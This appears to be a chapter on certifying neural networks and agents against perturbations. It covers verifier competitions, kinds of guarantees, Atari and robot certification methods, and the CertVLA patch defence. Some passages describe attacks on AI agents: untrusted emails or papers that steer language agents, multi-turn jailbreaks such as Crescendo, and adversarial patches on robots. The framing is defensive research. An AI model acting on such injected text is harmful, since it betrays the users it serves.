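The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property and a time limit. A verifier can solve it by proving that the property holds or by finding an input that violates it. The organisers run the verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost.

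α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it solved 2,575 of the 2,699 questions in the main track, or 95%, according to the results in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The small drop does not mean that verifiers got worse, because the main track grew from 16 sets of questions to 24. The total also depends heavily on one set about very small sentence classifiers, which supplied almost a third of the 2026 questions. α,β-CROWN solved all of those and 91% of the rest.

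Its results on eight of the 2026 sets show how much the difficulty varies:

| Set | Networks | Property | Proofs | Counter-examples | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance, 13,000 parameters | Suitable turn advice across ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classifiers, 4,000 parameters | Same label throughout a box around a sentence's numerical representation and those of its variants | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
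| CIFAR-100 | Image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Same label under small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Image classifier, 3.6 million parameters | Same label under small pixel changes | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| ViT | Vision transformers, 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same label at L∞ radius 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet classifier, 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
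| Certified training | Networks like those in the previous table | Same label at L∞ radii from 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 60 |
| Traffic signs | Sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label under L∞ changes | 0 | 36 | 45 |

These percentages are not certified accuracies, because the test problems were selected by difficulty. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT sets exclude images that plain CROWN could certify, and the certified-training set deliberately includes verification problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

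A network's parameter count does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every verification instance for VGG16 but only 62% of those for transformers less than a thousandth of its size, partly because attention layers are hard to bound. Some of the VGG16 instances change only a single pixel value, which probably leaves most neurons stable.

Verifiers have improved a lot on the aircraft networks, which each have five inputs and 300 neurons. Early verifiers took between seconds and days per question and never finished some of them. α,β-CROWN now answers all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds each, many of them in about two seconds.

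Much of this power comes from branching. A deliberately simple entrant, SuperSimple, tries an attack and then linear relaxation, but never splits the problem. It produced 544 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 1,982, though it also ran without a graphics processor. Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 questions with no answers that the organisers marked wrong. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

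### When a verifier gets it wrong

A sound method can still produce false proofs if its implementation has a bug. Competition organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they accept a proof unless another program finds a valid counterexample. In 2026, a verifier called ACT returned proofs for all 200 problems in the ViT benchmark, while α,β-CROWN returned 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find adversarial examples, so a false proof would be hard to expose. On other benchmarks, the organisers marked ten of ACT's answers wrong. Its perfect ViT score is therefore weak evidence that its method is better.

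Rounding causes errors too. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an input very close to the boundary can violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. In 2025 the organisers first accepted 190 proofs from a verifier called NNV on the CIFAR-100 set. When they allowed counterexamples to miss the required output by up to a millionth, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong.

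Some benchmarks test directly for false proofs. SoundnessBench, for example, contains planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer marked wrong on it in 2026, its only one in the main track. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to output proofs that others can check.

### Comparison with randomized smoothing

These certificates avoid smoothing's small risk of a false result, apart from software and rounding errors, and they apply to the original network instead of a vote over noisy copies of the input. But the verifier needs a way to bound every type of layer, while smoothing can treat the model as a black box.

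Formal verification can also prove more than that a network's answer stays the same. In one set of competition problems, the networks predict how long an aircraft part will last. Verifiers must check, among other things, whether the prediction always moves in the right direction when certain sensor readings rise or fall.

Smoothing does better on large networks and full-size photographs. Changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour picture by 1/255 is an L2 change of 1.52, so a smoothing certificate with radius 2 covers all such changes. Carlini and colleagues reached 29.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet at that radius. Certified training reached a similar 27.8% on TinyImageNet, which has much smaller pictures and 200 classes instead of 1,000.

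Smoothing loses this advantage for larger L∞ changes. An L∞ change of 8/255 corresponds to an L2 change of 12.2, more than three times the largest radius that smoothing can certify with 100,000 noisy copies and σ = 1.0. Certified training can provide guarantees at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but at that radius the network in the table misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered pictures.

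## What should a certificate for an agent say?

A certificate for a classifier guarantees that the label stays the same for every input in the perturbation set. A certificate for an agent could guarantee that each action stays the same. It could instead cover the reward, the states that the agent reaches, or the data that can affect its actions. The choice of guarantee matters because some of these guarantees can hold for an agent that fails completely.

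A car drives towards an obstacle at 10 m/s and needs 10 m to stop. Its sensor measures the distance every 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 1 m. Each reading may be wrong by up to 2 m in either direction. The car brakes whenever the reading is 15 m or less.

### Seven candidate statements

In the formulas below, s is the true state, B(s) is the set of observations an attacker or a fault may present in its place, and π(o) is the action the policy takes when it observes o. For the car, s is the true distance and B(s) contains every reading from s − 2 to s + 2.

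- Unchanged action: π(o) = π(s) for every o in B(s). The agent does what it would have done with an accurate observation. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify this for game-playing agents.
- Acceptable action: π(o) is in G(s) for every o in B(s), where G(s) is a set of actions that are good enough in state s.
- Bounded return: the expected return is at least some number, whatever the attacker does. Kumar and colleagues prove statements of this kind for smoothed policies, which add random noise to their observations.
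- Safety: no permitted attack leads to a state in the unsafe set U at any step up to the horizon T.
- Authorization: Safe(z, a) holds for one proposed action a and every z that the observed data might plausibly stand for. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, build a gate, a separate check that allows or refuses an action, on this principle.
- Noninterference: π(q, d) = π(q, d′) for any two pieces of untrusted data d and d′, where q is the user's request. The data cannot influence the action at all. If the policy involves chance, the probabilities of its actions must be equal. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, prove a version of this for language agents.
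- Probability: a property holds with at least, or at most, probability p when the inputs come from a declared distribution D. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, bound how often an agent picks a suitable tool.

These statements can be combined. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), for instance, describes a monitor that computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent enters an unsafe state, and blocks the proposed action if the bound is too high.

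### What holds for the braking car

Sensor error can change the car's action at any true distance above 13 m and up to 17 m. At 14 m, an accurate reading would make the car brake, but the sensor may show 16 m, and the car would keep going. At full speed the car takes four readings in this range, so errors can affect four decisions in a row.

The car never hits the obstacle, even though the unchanged-action certificate fails. Within 13 m of the obstacle, every possible reading is 15 m or less, so the car has to brake. In the worst case, it gets a reading above 15 m when it is just over 13 m away, then travels another metre before the next reading. It then starts braking more than 12 m from the obstacle and stops with more than 2 m to spare. Errors further out might make it brake briefly and release the brake, but then it arrives more slowly and needs less room to stop.

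Moving the threshold wouldn't fix the unchanged-action certificate. At distance s, the largest sensor error that leaves the action unchanged is just under the gap between s and 15 m, which shrinks to nothing as the car approaches 15 m. Any rule that brakes at some distances and not at others has a switching point like this. Only a car that always brakes or never brakes avoids it, so a car that never brakes gets a certificate with an unlimited radius even though it crashes.

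The safety proof needs only that

threshold − sensor error − distance between readings ≥ stopping distance.

Here that is 15 − 2 − 1 = 12, which exceeds 10. The inequality would hold for sensor errors of up to 4 m.

The acceptable-action statement can establish safety one step at a time. Suppose keeping going is acceptable if the car could still stop by braking at the next reading. At 10 m/s, this means being at least 11 m away. The car always brakes when it is within 13 m, so it never takes an unacceptable action, and each acceptable action leaves it able to stop. This argument covers every sequence of sensor errors without listing them. But working out which actions are acceptable requires a correct model of the car's motion.

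A gate can make a similar calculation from the sensor reading alone. If the reading is r, the car may be as close as r − 2, and it will be 1 m closer by the next reading. The gate can let it keep going if r − 3 is at least 10, so r must be at least 13 m. The car brakes at 15 m anyway, so this gate would never override it.

To bound the return, we need to define a reward. Suppose the car loses 1 point for each metre between its final position and the obstacle, and 100 points for a crash. With accurate readings, it loses between 4 and 5 points. Under the worst sensor errors, it brakes at 17 m and loses 7 points, so its return is at least −7. A different car that crashes in 1% of approaches and otherwise stops 4 m short has an average return of −4.96. This second car would look better on a certificate about average return, although it is much less safe.

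*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) avoids this problem by scoring reward and safety cost separately. One attacker in the paper tries to increase the agent's cost, and another tries to increase its reward. A lower bound on return gives no protection against the second attacker, who might, for example, get a car to drive dangerously fast.

Noninterference is far too strong for the car. If the sensor counts as untrusted, the car has to ignore it, so again it must either always brake or never brake. The requirement is reasonable for some language agents' tasks. An agent that summarises an email has to use the email's text in the summary, but that text should not affect whether the agent forwards the user's files. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that research on information flow allows for such cases by explicitly listing the permitted flows.

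Other tasks require the agent to base its decision on untrusted material. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the example of an agent that reviews scientific papers. Its verdict has to depend on the paper, but it shouldn't improve because the paper calls itself the best work in its field. They therefore propose a weaker requirement, which they call judgment integrity:

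J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d) for every task-irrelevant δ.

J is the agent's verdict, and d ⊕ δ is the paper with text δ added. An addition is task-irrelevant if it doesn't change the verdict that a correct reviewer would reach. This is the right goal, but it is hard to certify because deciding which additions are irrelevant requires knowing the correct verdict. Qu and colleagues also point out that CaMeL, a system that prevents untrusted data from choosing an agent's tool calls, does not protect judgments like these.

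A probability statement depends heavily on the distribution it assumes. Suppose a designer lowers the braking threshold to 12.5 m. In the worst case, the car then starts braking just over 9.5 m from the obstacle, which is too late. Assume that the position of the first reading is random. If the errors are independent and spread evenly between −2 and +2 m, the car crashes in only about 0.5% of approaches, because a crash requires several readings in a row to be too high. If an attacker adds 2 m to every reading, it crashes in half of them. A certificate that the crash rate is below 1% under evenly spread errors would be true, but it would not limit the crash rate under this attack.

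### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues formalized the general problem of false observations as the state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds a perturbation set B to an ordinary Markov decision process. At each step, the attacker sees the true state s and shows the agent an observation o from B(s). The agent chooses its action based on o, but the next state depends on that action and the true state s.

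For a fixed policy π, the worst-case return V(s) from each state satisfies

V(s) = min over o in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | o) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The two sums give the expected reward for this step plus the discounted worst-case return from the next state. The minimum represents the attacker's choice of observation. We can solve the equation by starting with V = 0 everywhere, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the new values. Zhang and colleagues prove that this converges to the true worst case. This method is practical only when there are few enough states to list, which rules out a game played from screen images.

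Their proof treats the attacker as an agent in an ordinary decision process, whose actions are the false observations and whose reward is the victim's loss. In such a process, remembering the past gives no advantage over seeing the current state, so the formula also covers attackers with memory, as long as the victim's policy has no memory and the attacker's limit applies to each step separately. If the attacker has a single budget for the whole episode, as in Kumar and colleagues' work, the state must also include the remaining budget.

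Finding the best policy is harder than evaluating a given one. In Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment, the states form a circle, and the agent can stay where it is or move to the next state. It earns 1 point for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3. The discount is 0.99, so earning a point at every step gives a discounted total of 100. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time. The first four rows of the table give Zhang and colleagues' results, and the last row follows from the same equation.

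| Policy | Worst-case return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in states 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move with probability 50%, whatever it sees | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move with probability 10%, whatever it sees | 61 | 66 | 63 |

The first policy would earn 100 from every state if its observations were accurate, but the attacker can always show it a false state that leads it to take the wrong action. The other policies don't use their observations, so false ones cannot lower their reward.

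No policy based only on the current observation is best from all three states. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must always stay when it sees state 2 or state 3. To earn anything from state 1, it must therefore sometimes move when it sees state 1. But then the attacker can show it state 1 while it is in state 2, and its return from state 2 falls below 100. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) proves a similar result for groups of agents.

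We can still certify a particular policy, since its worst-case return is well defined from every state. But a certificate about return has to specify where the episode starts. For example, "always stay" is the best policy in the table from state 2 and among the worst from state 1.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, found a condition under which the conflict disappears. If the ideal action is the same throughout B(s) for every state s, then the best policy without an attacker is also the best policy with one. They argue that in complicated tasks the exceptions make up a very small share of all states, but an agent may still have to pass through them. For example, if a car should ideally start braking at a particular distance from an obstacle, it has to cross the band around that distance every time it approaches.

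Zhang and colleagues also prove a general bound on how much return an attacker can take away. The loss is at most

2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest reward) × (largest change in action probabilities).

The change in action probabilities is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the old and new actions have nothing in common. The bound is very loose for long episodes. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the first factor is 19,802, although the agent can lose at most 100 points in total. The bound is informative only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than about 0.5%. For a deterministic policy like the car's, the bound is useless if the attacker can change even one action. Zhang and colleagues use it mainly to justify a training method that discourages such changes.

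### Five tests of a meaningful certificate

The perturbation set has to match the errors or attacks the agent could face. For the car, engineers could measure how far the sensor's readings stray from the true distance. If the sensor froze at 20 m, its error would soon fall outside the set and the safety proof would no longer apply. For a deliberate attacker, the set should contain changes that could pass unnoticed. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests including a road sign altered to show a different speed limit, since a car may have no way to detect the change. A speed-limit sign altered to look like a stop sign can be left out because a simple check might catch it.

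Realistic sets are harder to define for text. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, study attempts to talk a chatbot into harmful answers over several messages. In their experiments, the attacker may change up to five characters of a reference message. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover changes in meaning, which real attacks such as Crescendo rely on. Crescendo leads a model gradually towards a harmful answer.

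The certified property also has to matter to people. People want a car that doesn't crash, and an unchanged action matters only if it helps prevent crashes. For language agents, the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) recommends stating safety as the probability of violating a policy, such as a less than 0.01 probability that the agent accesses data without first authenticating. Only one of the studies it included addressed probabilistic safety.

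A certificate against attack must allow for an attacker who adapts. With the braking threshold at 12.5 m, an attacker who watches the car needs to alter only the two readings taken between 10.5 and 12.5 m from the obstacle. An attacker who had to pick two of the last 100 readings in advance and at random would have a 1 in 4,950 chance of choosing the right pair. Tests with randomly timed errors would therefore greatly underestimate the danger.

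Liu and colleagues consider attackers who adapt, seeing the state of the conversation before choosing each message. They define robustness over k turns as the lowest probability, across all such attackers, that every turn stays safe. If each turn is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guarantee for the whole conversation is 0.60 after 10 turns and 0.08 after 50. They construct a system in which these are the exact probabilities, so a better guarantee needs further assumptions.

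One of their assumptions is that, with probability at least β, a safe conversation stays safe for another turn and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. This gives a guarantee of βᵏ, which they present as an improvement when β is higher than the worst-case safety of a single turn. But β, as they define it, can't be higher than the true worst case, because it counts only turns that stay safe. The assumption can help only when the known bound for a single turn is lower than the true value. They also estimate β by sampling in their experiments.

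Adaptation complicates statistical guarantees too. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that each step of a language agent depends on earlier steps, while standard sampling bounds assume independent samples. One solution, used by Yeon and colleagues, is to treat each episode as one sample and start every episode afresh. The result then applies to the declared way of generating episodes, including any adaptation built into it, but not to a cleverer attacker.

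A certificate should also specify exactly what the proof covers. The car's proof covers a braking rule and a stopping distance of 10 m. On ice, the car might need 20 m, so the proof no longer applies even though the rule is the same. Similarly, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model produces harmful output in response to one fixed prompt, so a new prompt needs a new calculation.

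Proofs about software can have the same problem if the program that runs differs from the one in the proof. Garby and colleagues avoid it by verifying the interpreter that actually calls the language model. Delattre and colleagues distinguish "policy-certified" decisions, where the proof covers the written rules, from "gate-certified" ones, where it covers a network trained to imitate them. A gate-certified decision can still break the rules if the network learned them badly.

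Finally, the agent has to remain useful. A parked car satisfies every safety certificate about collisions with stationary obstacles. For the braking car, we can calculate how much usefulness is lost to safety. The lowest safe threshold is the stopping distance plus the sensor error plus the distance between readings. With an error of 2 m this is 13 m, and the car stops at most 5 m short of the obstacle. With an error of 10 m the threshold rises to 21 m, and the car may stop as much as 21 m short. Better proof methods can't lower these thresholds, because with any lower threshold some sequence of permitted errors causes a crash. Delattre and colleagues prove the equivalent for authorization gates. A sound gate has to refuse an action whenever the data could plausibly stand for a case in which it is unsafe, so it refuses some actions that are actually safe.

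## Can each single action be certified?

An agent that chooses from a short list of actions works much like a classifier at each step, so methods that certify a classifier's labels can also certify the agent's actions. But an agent usually has to act even when it has no certificate, whereas a classifier can abstain. Many robots choose from a continuous range of actions, such as steering angles. Almost any disturbance changes such an action a little, so a certificate has to limit the size of the change rather than rule it out.

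### Choosing the action with the best worst case

Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CARRL, a safeguard for trained deep Q-networks. These networks normally take the action with the highest estimated return. CARRL assumes that the true state could be anywhere within a set distance of the observation. It uses linear relaxation to compute a lower bound on each action's estimated return over that region, and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

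Suppose a robot is approaching a pedestrian. At the observed position, the network estimates the value of going straight as 0.9 and of turning as 0.7. Over all the positions where the pedestrian might really be, the value of going straight lies between 0.2 and 0.95, and the value of turning between 0.6 and 0.75. CARRL selects turning because it has the higher lower bound. It also certifies a limit on how much value this choice could give up, which is the highest upper bound of any action minus the lower bound of the chosen one, or 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35 here.

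This certificate concerns the network's estimates, which may be wrong. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a longer version of the work, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) assume that the network has learned the true values. In their pedestrian simulation, a robot that allowed for very large position errors ran away and never reached its goal. They partly blame this assumption, because extreme caution took the robot into situations unlike those in its training, where its estimates were unreliable.

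CARRL worked well with moderate settings. In cartpole, a simulated cart has to keep a pole balanced for up to 200 steps. An attack that shifted each of the four measurements by up to 0.075 cut the ordinary agent's average from 200 steps to 105, and CARRL restored it to 200. In Pong, the attacker moved the image of the ball down by up to seven pixels. This left so few possible true positions that the agent could check them all and needed no bounds. It scored best when it allowed for roughly the shift the attacker used, and worse when it allowed for more.

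### How often the action stays the same

Zhang and colleagues used bounds to measure something narrower, the share of steps at which they could prove that no perturbation changes the action. This share is the action certification rate. They trained deep Q-networks on four Atari games, adding a penalty based on an upper bound on how far any other action's value could rise above the best action's under perturbation. The table gives their results for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel.

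| Game | Score without attack | Score under attack | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,235 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

In RoadRunner, the bounds certified fewer than half of the actions, yet the attack did not lower the score. Either the bounds were too loose or the changes of action they did not rule out did little harm. The certification rate depends heavily on training, as it does for classifiers. Zhang and colleagues trained a second set of agents against attacks instead of using bounds. The Pong agent from that set also kept its score of 21 under attack, but none of its actions could be certified.

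The rate covers the situations an agent meets when nobody is attacking it. In a game without chance, a rate of 100% therefore also certifies the score for that starting position, but a rate of 98.4% does not.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) reuses this measure for Lipschitz networks, which are built on the same principle as LipNeXt. In tests with perturbations of up to 20/255, its RoadRunner agent averaged 32,433 points, compared with 25,325 for the best earlier method, but neither score is guaranteed.

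### Certifying an action by smoothing

CROP, the method of Wu and colleagues, applies randomized smoothing to the values that a deep Q-network gives to its actions. The agent adds Gaussian noise to many copies of its observation, averages each action's value over the copies, and takes the action with the highest average. Let q₁ be the best action's average and q₂ the runner-up's, rescaled so that the network's lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. The action stays the same for every L2 change smaller than

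r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)).

This is Cohen and colleagues' formula with values in place of vote shares. If q₁ is 0.8, q₂ is 0.6 and σ is 0.1, the radius is 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253), or about 0.029. As with classifiers, the noise level involves a trade-off, and the best level depends on the game and the agent.

A Q-network has no fixed output range, so Wu and colleagues estimate one from sample episodes and clip any value that falls outside it. Clipping keeps the certificate sound even if the estimate is poor. But a wide range brings the rescaled values closer together, which shrinks the certified radius.

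They use 10,000 noisy copies at each step. To allow for sampling error, they lower q₁ and raise q₂ by a margin of about 0.012, which gives each bound a 5% chance of error. In the example, this cuts the radius from 0.029 to about 0.026. If the two averages are less than about 0.024 apart, there is no certificate. The 5% applies to each bound at each step, so some certificates could be wrong over the 500 steps of a test episode.

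CROP's theorem doesn't quite cover the running agent, because the theorem describes exact averages and the agent uses sampled ones. Near the edge of the certified radius, the two best actions can be almost tied, and a sample may put the wrong one first. Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstains in such cases, while CROP's agent takes the action with the highest sampled average, whether or not it has a certificate.

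Wu and colleagues compared agents from several training methods on Pong and Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. Oikarinen and colleagues' agent had the largest certified radii on Freeway, and Zhang and colleagues' bound-trained agent had the largest on Pong. Radii were much larger overall on Freeway, where three agents lost no points even at σ = 4.0, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1. Good play in Freeway may consist mostly of moving forward, which requires little information from the screen. If so, these agents resemble the car that never brakes, whose action is perfectly stable because it ignores its sensor.

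In Pong, noise levels (σ) of 0.01 to 0.03 suited almost all the agents, which keeps the certificates small. With 10,000 copies, the certified radius can't exceed 2.25σ, even if the best action has the highest possible value and the runner-up the lowest. At σ = 0.03 the limit is about 0.07, the same as changing one pixel by 7% of its range. Bound propagation certified every action of Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent against changes of 1/255 per pixel. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 picture, a common input size for these games, by that much has an L2 size of 0.33.

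Smoothing can still help where bounds fail. The agents that Zhang and colleagues trained under attack had certification rates of zero, but Wu and colleagues found that smoothed versions of them had high certified robustness.

The certified radius in Pong rises and falls as the ball travels back and forth, in a cycle of about 80 frames. It is small while the ball moves towards the opponent, because the agent's next move hardly matters and its actions have similar values. The radius grows slowly after the opponent returns the ball, then rapidly as the ball nears the agent's paddle, when the right move has a much higher value than a wrong one. So the actions with the smallest radii are often the ones that matter least. An average over all the steps would therefore make this agent look more fragile than it is, since an attacker who waits for the decisive frame would have to exceed the largest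 radius to change the agent's action.

### When actions are continuous

For agents with continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues bounded how far perturbations could move each action. Two of their simulated robots show that a small change in action doesn't guarantee a good result. Each control signal runs from −1 to 1, so the widest possible range is 2. For a one-legged hopping robot, they proved that perturbations could move the signals only within a range averaging 0.025, yet the strongest attack cut its return from 3,128 to 1,202. For an agent balancing a pendulum, the proven range was 0.787, but no attack lowered its return. Small changes in action repeated at every step may be enough to topple the hopper, while the pendulum's bound may be loose.

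Tight bounds on actions are more useful as part of a proof about the whole system. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) train agents by computing a set containing all the actions an agent might take under a permitted perturbation, and penalising the size of that set. If the possible actions stay close together, the states that follow also stay closer together, so a verifier carries less uncertainty from one step to the next.

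The enclosures are zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points that can be reached from a centre by moving along each of a list of vectors, forwards or backwards, by up to that vector's length. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly to another. For an activation function, the method adds new vectors to cover the approximation error. Neurons that depend on the same input share vectors, so zonotopes avoid some of the looseness of plain intervals.

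The agent has two networks, an actor that picks the action and a critic that estimates the resulting return. Ordinary training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. Wendl and colleagues do this for the centre of the action set and add a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the set's width, which pulls all the other possible actions towards the centre. In one version, the critic handles sets too. Its loss is

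½(c − y)² + (η/ε) ln(width),

where c is the centre of its output set, y is the target return, ε is the perturbation radius and η sets the weight of the penalty.

On simple control tasks, such as flying a simulated quadrotor to a set height, set-based training produced agents that could be verified for perturbations up to nine times larger than other training methods allowed. Agents trained against particular attacks did well against those attacks, but their guaranteed returns were no better than those of ordinary agents. Set-based agents were also faster to verify. On a navigation task, one verifier took 2 seconds for the set-based agent and 423 seconds for an ordinary one, and two of the four verifiers tested couldn't verify the ordinary agent at all.

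Training alone provides no guarantee, so each trained agent must still be verified. The networks were small, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and current verifiers can't handle the physics of more complex simulated robots such as the hopper. The version that penalises only the action set took up to twice as long to train as an ordinary agent. It also behaved more cautiously, and its quadrotor reached the target height more slowly.

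### Masking a patch that could be anywhere

Vision-language-action models control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They are far larger than the networks that Wendl and colleagues verified, and the attacks on them can be physical, such as a printed patch on a table. A patch can completely change the pixels it covers, so a small norm ball doesn't describe it. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead limits where the attacker can make changes. The attacker may put anything inside one region of each camera image that fits in a square of side P, and the region can move between decisions.

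Nobody knows in advance where the patch will be, so the defence uses a set of square masks that together leave it nowhere to hide. Each mask paints over one fixed part of the image. Suppose the masks have side M and start every s pixels. Along one axis, the last mask to start at or before the patch starts at most s − 1 pixels before it. This mask covers the whole patch if

s − 1 + P ≤ M,

and the same applies along the other axis. Masks 75 pixels wide that start every 38 pixels can therefore cover any patch up to 38 pixels wide.

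Covering masks come from PatchCleanser, a 2022 defence for image classifiers by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal. It tests a label by adding a second mask to an already masked picture and checking whether the label survives. Lu and colleagues adapt this test to robot actions in four steps:

1. Cover the image with a first mask, i, and let the model predict a short sequence of actions, Aᵢ.
2. Add each mask j in turn as a second mask, and predict a sequence Aᵢⱼ.
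3. If every Aᵢⱼ is close enough to Aᵢ, certify Aᵢ and carry it out.
4. Otherwise, try another first mask. If none passes, carry out a fallback action without a certificate.

Even if the first mask misses the patch, at least one of the second masks covers it, and the model then makes the same prediction it would have made without the patch. Aᵢ is close to every two-mask prediction, so it is close to this one, and the defence works without identifying which mask removed the patch.

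"Close enough" needs a definition because hiding part of an image changes a robot's actions slightly even without an attack. Lu and colleagues measure the difference between two action sequences as a fraction of the largest difference possible, averaged over the steps and controls. For each pair of masks, they calculate Qᵢⱼ, the 95th percentile of this difference in clean (attack-free) episodes. Dividing each pair's difference by its Qᵢⱼ puts all the pairs on a common scale.

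They then set one tolerance, τ, for all pairs. For each episode in a second set of clean episodes, they find the smallest tolerance at which every decision would have passed the check. They sort these scores and set τ to the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of episodes in the second set and α is the share of clean episodes that the check may reject. With 99 episodes and α = 0.5, τ is the 50th smallest score. If new clean episodes resemble those in the second set, each passes with probability at least 1 − α.

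By the main theorem, whenever a decision passes the check, the executed action sequence differs from a patch-free, two-mask prediction by at most τQᵢⱼ, apart from a negligible constant. This holds for any patch within the size limit, even if the attacker adapts it as the robot moves. If every decision in a run passes, the whole run has a certificate. The size limit applies to the patch as it appears in the camera image, so a patch that fits from a distance could become too large as a camera on the robot's wrist approaches it.

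Lu and colleagues tested the defence on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. They attacked it with printed patches and objects with adversarial surface textures. The table shows averages over four groups of tasks.

| Model | Patch: success | Patch: success with certificate | Texture: success | Texture: success with certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
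| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| π₀ | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π₀.₅ | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Some results were weaker than the averages. On the group of long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in only 40% of runs with adversarial textures. Certifying against larger patches also lowered both success and certification rates.

They also ran ten trials of a pick-and-place task on a real robot controlled by π₀.₅. The robot succeeded in 90% of trials without a patch and 40% with one. The defence raised the success rate with a patch to 60%, and 30% of trials were both successful and certified. With only ten trials, the improvement from four successes to six could easily be chance, and the three certified successes are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

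### What a CertVLA certificate proves

OpenVLA-OFT's 94% is the share of runs against particular patches in which every decision passed the check and the robot finished its task. Unlike a classifier's certified accuracy, it isn't guaranteed to hold against every permitted attack. An attacker who can't get a bad action certified may still be able to prevent certification with a different patch that makes the masked predictions disagree. The robot would then carry out the fallback action, which the theorem doesn't cover.

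The fallback is the one-mask prediction with the smallest disagreement found so far. The algorithm stops testing a first mask as soon as one second mask fails, so this prediction might have done much worse on the untested masks. A designer could make the robot stop instead of using the fallback, since the check finishes before the robot moves. But then an attacker might be able to stop the robot with a patch.

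Even a fully certified run might not complete its task. The theorem shows that the robot acted much as the model would have with the patch hidden. If the masks also hide the cup the robot should pick up, the two predictions could agree and both be wrong. To prove that a certified run succeeds, Lu and colleagues also assume that every run whose actions all stay this close to patch-free predictions reaches its goal. Experiments can support this assumption but can't establish it for every run. Their success figures don't test it directly, because they count runs that were both certified and successful and leave out any certified runs that failed.

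The tolerance could also hide an important error. The robot in the physical trials has seven controls, one of which usually opens and closes the gripper on such arms. Fully reversing that control while leaving the other six unchanged gives an average difference of only 1/7, or about 0.14. If τQᵢⱼ is larger than that, the check would accept a robot that drops the cup when it should hold it. Smaller errors could add up over many decisions if they all push the arm in the same direction.

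Lu and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the calibration guarantees only that at least half of clean episodes will pass. This makes τ roughly the median calibration score, and about half of new clean episodes should fail. Yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's runs passed under a patch attack, which should make passing harder. Tied scores, a small calibration set, or calibration episodes that were harder than the test episodes could explain the difference. Lowering α to 0.05 would raise the guaranteed pass rate to 95%, but only by increasing the tolerance, which would weaken each certificate. Each model also needs its own calibration, so one model may receive more certificates than another simply because its tolerance is larger.

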